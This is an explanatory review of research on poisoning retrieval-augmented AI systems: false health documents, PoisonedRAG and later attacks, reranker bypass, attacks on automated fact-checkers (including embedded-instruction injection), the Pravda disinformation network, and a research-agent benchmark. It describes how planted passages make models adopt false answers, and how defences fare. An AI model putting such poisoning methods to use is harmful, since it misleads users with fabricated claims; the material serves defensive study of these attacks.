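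Small differences in the table deserve little weight. With no documents, GPT-5 scored 7 points below GPT-4.1 on general health, a difference of two questions. The published margins of error for the adversarial rows are usually 6 or 7 points, which match what one gets by treating every document as an independent test. Ten documents about duct tape and warts are not independent, so the real margins are wider. The gap between the paraphrases and the Liar texts is far too large for the wider margins to matter.

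### Why COVID questions hold up better

When given a harmful document, GPT-4.1 answered 70.3 percent of COVID questions correctly, compared with 37.7 percent of general health questions. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers may have put more effort into training models to resist COVID misinformation, or that the training data may have contained so much of it that models learned to reject it. They did not test either explanation.

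The models may also have learned more about COVID than about other health topics. Without documents, Phi-4 answered 95.3 percent of the COVID questions correctly and 66.7 percent of the general ones, and three other models showed gaps of 9 to 23 points. GPT-4.1 was about equally accurate on both sets, but it could still have been more confident in its COVID answers. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, models that had already stated an answer resisted contradiction more on well-known facts. Heavy coverage of COVID in the training data could produce the same resistance without any special safety training.

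The documents differ too: one set is news articles and the other is general web pages. This can't be the whole explanation, because Liar texts have no source page and still did less damage on COVID. Another possible explanation is that most of the COVID treatments in the set don't work, so a model that tends to answer that unproven remedies don't work would often be right whatever documents it was given. Separate results for treatments that work and treatments that don't would test this.

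### Mixing true and false documents

A search usually returns more than one document, so the study also gave GPT-4.1 three kinds of mixture.

In the paired test, the model read one helpful document and one false one. For general health questions that assumed the right answer, a Liar text alone had left 1.7 percent of responses correct. With a helpful document alongside it, accuracy rose to 39.1 percent when the helpful document came first and 45.0 percent when it came second. For imitations of same-question harmful pages, the figures were 7.4 percent alone, then 41.1 and 48.8 percent. On COVID, the same type gave about 55 percent alone, then 68.3 and 76.7 percent. (The text of the paper assigns these COVID figures to neutral questions, but its table suggests that they belong to questions that assumed the right answer.)

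With no documents, GPT-4.1 answered 92.5 percent of the same general health questions correctly, but a pair containing one true document and one Liar text left it with about half of that accuracy. Amirshahi and colleagues are therefore too generous in concluding that a helpful document in either position minimizes the impact of a false one. The loss of accuracy is partial only on average, since GPT-4.1 must have followed the true document in some pairs and the false one in others.

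The paper calls the effect of document order minimal because the margins of error mostly overlap. In all three cases it quotes, however, accuracy was 6 to 8 points higher when the helpful document came second, so the last document may have slightly more influence.

In the ranked-pool test, the experimenters cut every document into overlapping 512-word segments, and a ranking model picked the ten that best matched each question. Adversarial texts made up just under 80 percent of the documents but 92 percent of the chosen segments for COVID and 94 percent for general health. Only 5 percent of the chosen segments were helpful, an average of one for every two questions. GPT-4.1's accuracy on neutral questions was 24.9 percent for COVID and 13.0 percent for general health. Many pools can't have contained any helpful segments, so the loss of accuracy reflects missing true evidence as well as the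 presence of false evidence.

In the last test, the experimenters filled each pool with eight segments of one kind followed by two of the other. When eight were helpful, GPT-4.1 answered nearly every question correctly, often reaching 100 percent accuracy. When eight were false, accuracy depended on the type of falsehood. For COVID questions that assumed the right answer, it was 93.8 percent with rewritten harmful pages and 25.0 percent with Liar texts. For general health questions, it was 26.0 percent with reversed facts and 4.4 percent with Liar texts. When the question assumed the wrong answer, Liar texts reduced accuracy on general health to zero.

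These pools probably cover fewer questions than the main test. The percentages the paper quotes all match whole numbers of answers out of 16 for COVID and 23 for general health. At those sizes, one changed answer would move a result by 4 to 6 points.

The results for Liar texts on general health, with questions that assume the right answer, can be arranged by dose:

| Evidence | False share | Accuracy |
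|---|---|---|
| One helpful document | 0% | 97.4% |
| Eight helpful segments, two false | 20% | 100% |
| One helpful document, one false | 50% | 39.1% or 45.0%, depending on order |
| Two helpful segments, eight false | 80% | 4.4% |
| One false document | 100% | 1.7% |

Only the two ten-segment pools share a design, so the results don't show whether accuracy falls steadily between 20 and 80 percent false segments or drops sharply once false segments become the majority. The 50 percent row isn't comparable, because it comes from whole documents instead of segments, and from two sources instead of ten. In the pools, the majority always came first, so the order changed along with the share of false segments. Measuring how accuracy declines would require testing the same questions with three, four, five, six and seven false segments out of ten, in random order.

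The table provides some evidence that the share of false texts matters more than their count. Accuracy did not visibly fall when two of ten segments were false, but it fell by more than half when one of two documents was. If one clear false statement were enough to determine the answer, accuracy should have fallen in the first case too. GPT-4.1 seems instead to have followed the weight of the evidence. The comparison is loose, because the two false segments could be overlapping pieces of a single document.

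### How the wording of the question shifts the result

The assumptions in a user's question can increase or reduce the damage. For a treatment that works, such as Dupixent for eczema, the version that assumes the right answer has the user say that a doctor recommended the drug and ask how it works. In the version that assumes the wrong answer, the user has heard that the drug works, doesn't believe it and asks for agreement. For a treatment that doesn't work, the skeptical version is the one that assumes the right answer.

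For GPT-4.1 on general health, the effect was largest when the evidence left the model some room:

| Document in the prompt | User assumes right answer | Neutral | User assumes wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 88.9% | 66.7% |
| Helpful | 97.4% | 98.2% | 93.0% |
| Harmful | 50.9% | 37.7% | 32.6% |
| Liar | 1.7% | 4.4% | 1.7% |

A helpful document almost cancelled the effect of a wrong assumption, raising accuracy from 66.7 to 93.0 percent. With a Liar text, accuracy was already so low that the wording made little difference.

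Amirshahi and colleagues report that accuracy always falls from left to right across the columns, but their tables contain exceptions. On COVID questions with a helpful document, GPT-5 scored 86.0 percent when the user assumed the right answer and 95.8 percent when the user assumed the wrong one. The templates may be partly responsible, because they change more than the user's belief. One cites a doctor and asks for an explanation, while the other expresses doubt and asks for confirmation. A model that defers to doctors would do well on treatments that work and badly on those that don't, however it treated the user's opinion.

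*This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used more closely matched wording and newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study gave eight models real abstracts of clinical trials and asked the same question in positive and negative forms, such as how effective or how ineffective a treatment is. Two responses to the same positive question reached the same conclusion 76.2 percent of the time, compared with 72.0 percent for responses to opposite forms. When the user kept pressing the same view over four turns, the figures were 78.4 and 70.7 percent.

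Wording alone therefore changed few conclusions when all the evidence was sound. In the same experiment, nearly a quarter of the pairs disagreed even when the question and evidence were identical. An experimenter who runs a question once with clean evidence and once with a false document will mistake some of this ordinary variation for damage caused by the false document.

### How far the falsehood lies from the model's own belief

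The harmful health documents make a false case in different ways, but on a yes-or-no question they all reach the same false conclusion. When the answer is a number, it can be slightly or extremely wrong. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) used this range to measure how the size of an error affects how often models adopt a false answer. They collected nearly 1,300 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, and recorded each model's answer without documents. They then gave the models a page with the answer altered. They changed numbers to between a tenth and ten times the true value, moved dates by up to a century, and made changes to names that ranged from slight to absurd.

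In this experiment, models adopted the planted value less often the further it was from their own answer. For example, GPT-4o's own answer for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation was 20 milligrams, while the reference answer was 30. It accepted a page that gave 45 but kept its own answer when the page gave 3, 12 or 300. Models are therefore least protected against moderate errors, and a dose 50 percent too high can still harm a patient.

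Resistance also varied with the model and its confidence. When a model's own answer was right and the page was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the page's answer 60.8 percent of the time and Claude Opus 31.3 percent. Across the six subjects, each 10-point rise in the probability a model assigned to its own answer lowered its use of the page by 1 to 4.5 points.

Wu and colleagues used this pattern to build a simple correction. It compares the model's confidence with and without the page, each ranked against its usual level, and keeps the answer with the higher rank. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5 to 75.4 percent, but when the page was right, the model kept a wrong answer more often, in 8.5 percent of cases instead of 2.1.

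Adding four more pages to the prompt also cut GPT-4o's adoption of the false answer from 58.2 to 38.3 percent, perhaps because some of the extra pages contained the right answer or diluted the false one. Claude Opus's adoption of the false answer fell only slightly, and its use of correct pages fell from 90.1 to 77.8 percent.

These models are now old, but newer ones show a similar effect of plausibility. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge while a passage was in the prompt. It scored 89.2 percent when the passage agreed with its belief, 33.7 percent when the passage contradicted it plausibly and 71.8 percent when the contradiction was implausible. In one example, a plausible passage attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to the planet's gravity, and an implausible one attributes them to a dance party. The 33.7 percent score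 overstates the harm, because the plausible passages came from questions with more than one acceptable answer, so the answers GPT-5.2 adopted against its instructions were not always false.

A model that recognizes a false claim at first can still accept it after reading evidence for it. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), models judged whether claims were misinformation before and after reading fabricated evidence. In the hard setting, three rounds of this evidence reduced their accuracy by 43.8 to 82.5 percent of its original level. GPT-5 misjudged at least 800 false claims that it had identified correctly before reading the evidence.

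Models can also accept an absurd claim if enough consistent detail surrounds it. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the treatment throughout reports of real clinical trials with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a toxic substance. The nine models tested, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly reached the conclusion that the original trial supported, even when the treatment was a bowling ball or mustard gas. In one small model examined more closely, the internal representation of "toaster" shifted toward that of a medical treatment after about six mentions.

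This seems to contradict ClashEval, but the tests differ in two ways. ClashEval altered one answer that the model often already knew, while the altered trials presented a consistent body of data about something no model had a stored answer for. The questions also asked what "these studies" showed, so a model that reported a benefit from a bowling ball was following the request. But Mo and colleagues found that warnings were often missing. For toxic substances, up to 80 percent of the written reasoning showed no sign that anything was wrong.

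Instructions can make a model rely more on its own knowledge, as they did in Jeripity Venkata's tests, but they don't in every setting. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 used the page less when the prompt invited it to use its own judgment.

Warnings help weaker models less. Han, Jang and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* that a simple warning reduced adoption of misinformation by GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but made no significant difference to four smaller open models. Even explicit instructions to be skeptical did little in the altered trials, where no true evidence remained. Under those instructions, replacing a real treatment with an implausible one raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average for every model. Mo and colleagues also had Gemini check the evidence and flag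 anything implausible or dangerous, but the two small models that received these flags still tended to follow the evidence.

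## Planted passages in large collections: how damage grows and levels off

Amirshahi and colleagues put each false document directly into the prompt. A working RAG system instead retrieves a handful of texts for each question from a collection of thousands or millions, so planted text can be a tiny share of the collection and still be everything the model reads. The damage depends on how many planted texts reach the prompt and on what the other passages there contain.

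### Two hurdles: retrieval and belief

A planted text has two hurdles to clear. The retriever must rank it among the k passages that go into the prompt, and the model must then take its answer from that text instead of from the others. Over many questions, the adoption rate is roughly

adoption rate = P(1) × b(1) + P(2) × b(2) + … + P(k) × b(k),

where P(r) is the share of questions for which exactly r planted texts reach the prompt, and b(r) is the share of those questions on which the model then gives the planted answer. The formula ignores questions with no planted text in the prompt, because a system rarely gives the planted answer by chance.

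The adoption rate stays near zero if planted text either fails to reach the prompt or fails to lead the model to the planted answer. Zou and colleagues showed this with several kinds of planted text on Natural Questions (NQ), a standard set of factual questions. Texts that matched the question but stated no answer took every place in the prompt, but the system gave the planted answer to only 3 percent of questions. The rate was 2 percent for texts that could force the planted answer but never reached the prompt. It was 69 percent for texts that stated the false answer and took about half of the places, and 97 percent for texts that fully met both conditions.

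The number of passages the model reads, called the retrieval depth, limits how much of the prompt planted texts can fill. Five planted texts can fill a five-passage prompt. If all five are retrieved, they make up half of a 10-passage prompt, a quarter of a 20-passage prompt, and a tenth of a 50-passage prompt. Their share of the collection hardly matters. In the NQ collection, which holds 2,681,468 texts, five planted ones are only about one in 536,000.

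### PoisonedRAG: five texts among millions

Zou and colleagues' attack, PoisonedRAG, first appeared in 2024 and is the usual baseline for later work. The researchers had GPT-4 make up a wrong answer to each of 100 questions per dataset, then planted five texts of about 30 words each that supported it. The system read five passages per question. The results with PaLM 2, a Google model since withdrawn, were as follows:

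| Collection | Texts in the collection | Correct answers before planting | Planted answers after planting |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% |

The other models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, all several generations old. Their adoption rates were 88 to 98 percent. The size of the collection made no visible difference. When Zou and colleagues planted the same texts in a Wikipedia collection of 21 million passages, the rates were 94 to 100 percent.

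These figures are slightly too high for some models, because a program counted an answer as planted whenever it contained the planted words. It counted a success for the attacker even when GPT-4 wrote that John Williams composed *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe" and that Andrew Lloyd Webber composed it in this one. Checking by hand lowered GPT-4's rate on NQ from 97 to 92 percent. The prompt also told the model to answer from the passages, and Jeripity Venkata found that this instruction makes models much more likely to follow a false passage.

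Still, the model failed almost completely mainly because it had almost nothing else to read. Planted texts took 96 percent of the places on NQ, all of them on HotpotQA and 89 percent on MS-MARCO. To see what happens when other passages remain, Zou and colleagues set how many of the five passages were planted. The table gives the share of questions that received the planted answer, which is b(r) in the formula above.

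| Planted passages among the five | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

One planted passage did about half as much damage as five. On NQ, the second passage added 28 points, the third 8, and the fourth 6. The fifth, which removed the last clean text from the prompt, added 10. On the other two datasets, the fifth added 12 and 6 points, so a single clean passage among four planted ones still protected roughly a tenth of the questions.

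If planted passages never improve an answer, the NQ column also shows how the threshold varies across questions. About 48 percent of answers flip when one of the five passages is planted, another 28 percent at two, and the remaining quarter at three or more. The table doesn't include results for individual questions, so we can't confirm from it that each one has a fixed threshold.

Zou and colleagues also asked 1,000 questions that the attack did not target. The system retrieved planted texts for 0.3 percent of them, and none of the answers changed. Average accuracy therefore falls only slightly if targeted questions are a small share of what users ask, even when the system fails on nearly every targeted question.

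### Newer models and fuller collections

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks and seven defences under the same conditions, with GPT-4o-mini as the default model. PoisonedRAG did less damage in these tests. On NQ, planted texts again filled 96 percent of the five retrieval places, but the system gave the planted answer to only 62 percent of questions and the correct answer to 27 percent.

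The planted texts were retrieved as easily as before, so the difference lies in how often the models adopted their answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute it mainly to the language models. The prompts contained so little authentic text that many of the correct answers presumably came from what the models had learned in training. The comparison isn't exact, because the two studies used different questions and Zhang and colleagues had a model judge the answers instead of matching words. They also tested nine other models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4, and PoisonedRAG's adoption rate on NQ ranged from 54 to 76 percent. Those models have since been superseded too, but the results show no steady trend toward immunity.

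Changing the collection had a much larger effect than changing the model. Zhang and colleagues built two expanded versions of each dataset, one with a moderate number of added texts that state the correct answer and one with a large number.

| NQ collection | Planted share of the passages read | Planted answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 62% | 27% |
| Medium expansion | 48% | 11% | 65% |
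| Large expansion | 19% | 3% | 89% |

The added texts reduced the damage in two ways. They pushed planted texts out of the prompt, and they gave the model several statements of the right answer alongside the planted texts that remained. A comparison with the earlier table shows the second effect. When two of five passages were planted in Zou and colleagues' test, 76 percent of answers on NQ were the planted one. In the medium expansion, slightly more than two of five passages were planted on average, but only 11 percent of answers were the planted one.

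Part of that gap comes from the different models, and part may arise because many questions can have no planted passages even when the average is two. But the content of the clean passages probably explains most of it. Zhang and colleagues found that the original NQ collection usually supplies only one correct text among the top five. The other clean passages in Zou and colleagues' test were therefore mostly on topic but didn't contain the answer, so when one passage in five was planted, only about one other gave the correct answer. Amirshahi and colleagues' paired test, which also balanced planted and authentic evidence evenly, had a similar effect on GPT-4.1.

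The planted share of the prompt is an incomplete measure of dose. A prompt with one planted passage and four authentic ones is far safer than a prompt with one planted passage, one authentic one and three that don't address the question, yet the planted share is 20 percent in both. The ratio of planted to authentic passages predicts these results better, although no study here reports the dose that way.

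The content of the planted text can offset some of this protection. One attack in the benchmark plants texts that present the correct answer as out of date. In the medium expansion of NQ, these texts took 40 percent of the places, fewer than PoisonedRAG's, but produced the planted answer on 50 percent of questions, compared with 11 percent for PoisonedRAG. They still succeeded on 20 percent of questions in the large expansion of NQ and 44 percent in the large expansion of MS-MARCO. Besides competing with the authentic passages, these texts give the model a reason to discount them, and real collections contain enough outdated pages to make that reason plausible.

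### Does reading more passages help?

Studies disagree about retrieval depth. Zou and colleagues found that retrieving more passages reduced the damage. With the number of planted texts held at five, the additional passages were clean and the adoption rate fell. On HotpotQA, it fell from 99 percent at a depth of five to 41 percent at 50, where planted texts were about a tenth of the passages. Planting more texts raised the rate again. At a fixed depth, the rate rose with the number of planted texts until there were enough to fill the prompt, and then stayed flat.

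Zhang and colleagues found that most attacks on the original NQ collection stayed highly effective at all search depths tested, from 5 to 30. They attribute this to the scarcity of correct texts on each question, which means a deeper search adds mainly irrelevant ones. In the expanded collections, a deeper search retrieved more planted texts but also authentic ones, so the adoption rate did not rise. Two attacks that present the correct answer as out of date were exceptions, and did better at greater depth in the medium expansion of NQ.

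By contrast, *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) found that retrieving five passages instead of two raised the chance that a planted passage reached the prompt by 9 percentage points on average. With weaker retrievers, retrieving more passages often raised the adoption rate as well. The study tested all 432 combinations of two datasets, three retrievers, three retrieval depths, three database arrangements, two models and four ways of splitting the documents.

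Comparing search depth with the number of planted texts resolves much of the disagreement. A deeper search adds whichever passages rank next, so if five planted texts already hold the top five places, their share of the prompt shrinks as the depth grows past five. Pereira and colleagues planted one text per question in each compromised database and retrieved at most five passages, so a planted text in fourth place was left out of the prompt at a depth of two but included at five. Their results don't show what would happen at a depth of 20 or 50.

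The difference between Zou and colleagues' results and Zhang and colleagues' is harder to explain, since planted texts already dominated the top five in both studies. The studies used different models, and "most attacks" in the benchmark covers many besides PoisonedRAG. A lower adoption rate also doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers. Zou and colleagues' prompt allowed the model to say that it didn't know, and they didn't report accuracy at greater retrieval depths, so some of the apparent recovery at 50 passages could come from "I don't know" responses.

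### Copies, clean sources and the choice of retriever

Pereira and colleagues also tested what happens when the system searches a second database that holds a copy of the same documents. They used a regression to estimate the average effect of each change.

| Databases | Change in planted answers | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| One, with a planted text | baseline | baseline |
| Two, one of them clean | −4.4 points | +6.0 points |
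| Two, both with a planted text | +1.8 points | −0.6 points |

Doubling only the authentic texts (the middle row) improved the outcome, while doubling the planted and authentic texts together left it about the same as in the first row. This is what one would expect if the balance between the two matters more than the count of either. Pereira and colleagues emphasize that copying the planted text into both databases increases the damage, which is true in comparison with the middle row. The effects are small, though, and the paper gives no margins of error for them.

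The choice of retriever and model made a larger difference. Compared with BM25, which matches keywords, a vector-based retriever lowered the adoption rate by 7 points, and one that follows links between related documents lowered it by 14. This ranking of retrievers may hold only for the kind of text that Pereira and colleagues planted. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b gave the planted answer 17 points more often than Llama 4 Scout, partly because it declined to answer less often.

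### Rerankers and the effect of a single text

Many commercial systems add a reranker between the retriever and the language model. The retriever picks perhaps 100 candidates by comparing vectors, which is fast but imprecise. The reranker then processes each candidate together with the question and keeps the few it scores as most relevant. It doesn't check facts, but Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* that it still removes many planted texts.

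Yang and colleagues planted five texts for each of 500 NQ questions and used Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to answer from the top five passages. Without a reranker, PoisonedRAG's texts took 91 percent of those places, and the adoption rate was 72.6 percent. The MiniLM reranker cut their share to 24 percent and the adoption rate to 34.8 percent, and a second reranker lowered the adoption rate to 31.6 percent. The team had fine-tuned both rerankers only on 1,000 ordinary examples from the same dataset, and neither had been trained to recognize planted text. The team also normalized every candidate before reranking, so a reranker added without that step might help less.

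With the reranker, the system still adopted the planted answer on 34.8 percent of questions, but planting lowered its accuracy by only 8.8 points, from 37.4 to 28.6 percent. If no wrong answer became right, fewer than 9 of the 34.8 points come from questions the system would otherwise have answered correctly. On the rest, the planted text replaced one wrong answer with another.

Yang and colleagues then tested planted texts designed to get past rerankers. Even with the MiniLM reranker, these texts filled 84 percent of the places and brought the adoption rate back to 72.2 percent, while accuracy fell to 10.4 percent. Reranking had protected against the older texts because they did not match what rerankers score highly, and most of that protection was lost when the new texts did.

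The newer texts also worked in smaller numbers. A single one produced the planted answer on 58.6 percent of NQ questions, four fifths of the rate with five. On MS-MARCO, the rate was 31.6 percent with one text and 53.0 percent with five. With the same reranker, five PoisonedRAG texts produced the planted answer on only 34.8 percent of NQ questions and 24.4 percent of MS-MARCO questions. A defender who used PoisonedRAG to estimate how many planted texts the system can tolerate would have set the limit much too high.

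How well filtering passages after retrieval works also depends on the attack. TrustRAG, which combines filtering with changes to how the model answers, cut PoisonedRAG's adoption rate on NQ from 62 to 5 percent in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. Yang and colleagues found that the rate was still 48 percent when TrustRAG faced their stronger attack, and that it took about five times as long to answer. Unlike some other methods, TrustRAG has not been proved to withstand any specific number of planted passages.

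### Fact-checkers that split a claim into questions

A system that searches several times for one answer is harder to mislead with one repeated assertion. *FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two automated fact-checkers, DEFAME and InFact, which break a claim into smaller questions, search for evidence on each and combine the results into a verdict. It also tested a simple system that searches once, using the whole claim as the query.

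One of their examples is a claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. A planted text could state that close friends confirm the letter. But one of the fact-checker's questions is where the story first appeared, and a search for that leads to Scoopertino, a website that publishes satire about Apple. The planted text doesn't address that question, so the clean evidence answers it and can decide the verdict.

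The claims come from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims that professional fact-checkers have judged. Each claim has its own collection of web evidence, with 823 items on average. He and colleagues express the amount of planted text as a poison rate, the number of planted texts divided by the number of clean items for that claim. A rate of 1 percent means about eight texts. This is a far larger share than PoisonedRAG's five texts in 2.7 million, but the two rates aren't comparable, because every item in an AVeriTeC collection came from searches about the claim, while nearly everything in the NQ collection concerns something else.

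For each system, the test kept only claims that the system had judged correctly before any texts were planted. The table gives the percentage of DEFAME's verdicts that planted texts reversed, from supported to refuted or the other way round. Fact2Fiction, the attack that He and colleagues designed, plants texts that answer the smaller questions and contradict the reasons the fact-checker gave for its verdict. The embedded instruction is a form of prompt injection, included for comparison.

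| Poison rate | Planted texts per claim | Bare restatement of the false claim | Embedded instruction | PoisonedRAG | Fact2Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 8 | 17.8 | 19.3 | 33.5 | 42.4 |
| 2% | about 16 | 19.3 | 21.6 | 40.9 | 52.0 |
| 4% | about 33 | 19.7 | 22.3 | 45.0 | 58.4 |
| 8% | about 66 | 18.2 | 21.2 | 42.4 | 63.6 |

The two crudest attacks level off near 19 and 22 percent once the rate reaches 2 percent, and PoisonedRAG levels off in the low forties. Fact2Fiction keeps rising, but each additional text reverses fewer verdicts. On average, the first eight texts each reversed about 5 verdicts in every 100, the next eight about 1 each, and the last 33 about one sixth of a verdict each. He and colleagues found that Fact2Fiction was already the most effective attack at a rate of 0.1 percent, which is at most one planted text per claim.

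Splitting the claim into smaller questions reduced the damage from generic planted text. At a rate of 8 percent, PoisonedRAG reversed 57.4 percent of the simple system's verdicts, compared with 42.4 percent for DEFAME and 45.3 percent for InFact. This protection mostly disappeared when the planted texts addressed the smaller questions. Fact2Fiction reversed 65.7 percent of verdicts on the simple system, 63.6 percent on DEFAME and 59.9 percent on InFact.

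Counting only reversed verdicts understates the harm, because an attack can also change a correct verdict to "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". Across all types of error, Fact2Fiction at a 1 percent poisoning rate made 55.8 percent of DEFAME's correct verdicts wrong, and 65.3 percent of InFact's.

Some of these errors probably come from ordinary variation between runs, the kind Yun and colleagues measured. The comparison doesn't include a second run on clean evidence, so we can't tell how many. This matters most for the weakest attacks, where such variation may account for a good deal of the 18 to 22 percent. Ordinary variation can't explain the gaps between attacks, because they were all tested on the same claims.

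### Why the levelling-off point moves

In the formula for the two hurdles, the adoption rate levels off because the number of planted texts that reach the prompt approaches a maximum as the attacker plants more. From then on, the rate stays at b of that maximum, however many more texts the attacker plants. The height of the plateau therefore depends on how many places in the prompt the planted texts can take and how persuasive they are once there, and both depend on their content.

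On DEFAME, the bare restatement supplied 50 percent of the retrieved evidence at a poison rate of 1 percent and only 53 percent at 8 percent. The planted sentence repeats the claim, so it matches searches about the claim as a whole, but clean evidence matches searches on narrower questions better. Adding more copies therefore changes little.

PoisonedRAG's damage leveled off mainly because its additional texts kept supporting the same general assertion. As the poisoning rate rose from 2 to 8 percent, its share of the evidence DEFAME retrieved rose from 76.5 to 83.9 percent, but the share of verdicts it reversed rose only from 40.9 to 42.4 percent. Fact2Fiction's texts cover different questions, so adding more could still change a verdict. At the lowest rate, the two attacks supplied nearly equal shares of the evidence, about 65 percent, but Fact2Fiction reversed 42.4 percent of verdicts and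 PoisonedRAG 33.5 percent.

The level at which damage stops growing depends on the system as well as the attack. Damage from the embedded instruction levelled off near 22 percent on DEFAME and stayed between 13 and 16 percent on InFact, but on the simple system it reached 40 percent at the highest of these rates and was still rising. If a developer plants more and more copies of one kind of text and the damage stops at 20 percent, that is the limit for that kind of text only, and the remaining 80 percent of verdicts may be easy to reverse with another kind.

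Damage may also start rising again after it levels off. He and colleagues report that PoisonedRAG needed a rate of 16 percent, about 132 texts per claim, to match what Fact2Fiction achieved with 2 percent on DEFAME and 1 percent on InFact. If the match is close, PoisonedRAG's success on DEFAME rose from 42.4 percent to about 52 percent after hardly changing at lower rates. Their statement that Fact2Fiction kept improving on every system is slightly too strong, because its reversals on the simple system went from 66.0 percent at a rate of 4 percent to 65.7 percent at a rate of 8 percent.

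### Chatbots and the Pravda network

The best-known case outside the laboratory is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. The network publishes falsehoods more to influence chatbots' answers than to persuade readers directly, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In an audit published in March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false narratives from the network. The chatbots, which included ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity, repeated the false narratives in 33 percent of cases, according to Shumlianskyi's *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda* (2025).

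Chatbots can repeat an individual false claim much more often than that average. In August 2025, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had likened Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". The technology news site The Decoder reports that six of them repeated this fabricated claim as fact, and that Perplexity cited social media posts as credible sources for it.

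An audit of this kind measures how often chatbots adopt planted claims, but it has no clean condition for comparison. Auditors can't remove the network from the web and ask again, and they don't know how many of its pages each chatbot read. A chatbot may also have learned the claim in training or accepted the question's premise. Because NewsGuard chose narratives that the network was promoting, the 33 percent is not an error rate for ordinary questions about politics.

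Other researchers have replied that the main risk comes more from the uneven quality of online information than from foreign manipulation. They argue that chatbots repeat such claims mainly when few reliable sources cover the subject, and that the remedy is more trustworthy material on neglected issues. Their evidence is itself preliminary and narrow, but it fits the experiments. The same PoisonedRAG attack succeeded on 62 percent of NQ questions when correct texts were scarce and on 3 percent when they were plentiful.

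The two explanations are compatible. A propaganda network supplies the false pages, and because authentic pages on the topic are scarce, the prompt contains no competing ones. An invented quotation is an extreme case, because no authentic page mentions it until someone denies it. Before then, even a few false pages can be the only text that answers the question.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported more encouraging results. Reporters and NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia that had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots did surprisingly well, but readers needed to be more cautious with the AI summaries above search results, depending on the product. The narratives and some of the products differ from those in the 2025 audit, so we can't tell how much of the change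 comes from better models and how much from reliable sources having already covered the claims.

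## One false summary among true records: near-total failure in research agents

Unlike a RAG system that reads five passages and then answers, a research agent can search again when its first results are bad. It can also find the records behind a claim and check whether they support it. *DRNOISE*, published in July 2026, tests whether agents do this. It allows up to 100 rounds of searching, keeps all the true evidence available and adds one false document to the collection. Four of the five models lost between 66 and 88 percentage points of accuracy.

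### How a task is built

The benchmark has 100 tasks of ten kinds, such as choosing a supplier, ranking three candidates or adding up costs. For each task, the researchers wrote two sets of business records, which they call routes. Either route is enough to work out the answer, but no single record states it. The 1,650 records, 16 to 17 per task, are in a shared collection of background documents.

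One task asks which supplier held a valid safety certificate at the end of March 2024 and had no late deliveries among its three shipments that month. On one route, a vendor directory lists code V-73 as Brindle Components and V-18 as Orison Fabrication. Other records give certification expiry dates and each shipment's scheduled and actual arrival times. The agent has to match codes to names, check the certifications and compare the arrival times. Only Brindle meets both requirements. The other route leads to the same answer through payment records, which use different codes for the same companies, and gate punctuality records.

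The false document is a short supplier review from an invented trade publication, ProcurementPulse. It names Orison as the supplier that met both conditions. It contains no instructions to the agent, and nothing in its style marks it as false.

Ruling out Orison takes less work than identifying Brindle as the right supplier. One late shipment or expired certification is enough to prove the review wrong, but identifying Brindle requires checking that it meets every condition and that each rival fails at least one. An agent that checked the review could therefore reject it before knowing the answer.

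The companies are fictional, so a model can't rely on knowledge from its training. In other tests, that knowledge hides the damage from misleading evidence. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) gave 12 search systems documents of controlled quality and found that the systems answered many HotpotQA questions from memory even when every document they received was wrong.

### Results for five models

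All five models ran in the same simple agent program, which returned five excerpts per search. The figures are percentages averaged over three runs. The last column is conditional deference, the share of solved tasks on which the model switched to the planted answer.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with the false summary | Drop in points | Solved tasks that switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 70.3 | 72.6 |
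| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 87.7 | 98.1 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 81.0 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 66.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0 | 5.7 | 7.3 | 61.3 |

Qwen3-32B lost only 7.3 points because it scored only 13 with clean evidence. Qwen also has the lowest switching rate, but that rate is based on about 13 tasks per run, which were probably the easiest ones, so it isn't good evidence that Qwen resists false documents better than Gemini.

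Among the stronger models, clean accuracy is a weak predictor of resistance. MiMo and GPT-5.4 solved almost the same number of tasks with clean evidence, but MiMo switched its answer on nearly all of them and GPT-5.4 on four fifths.

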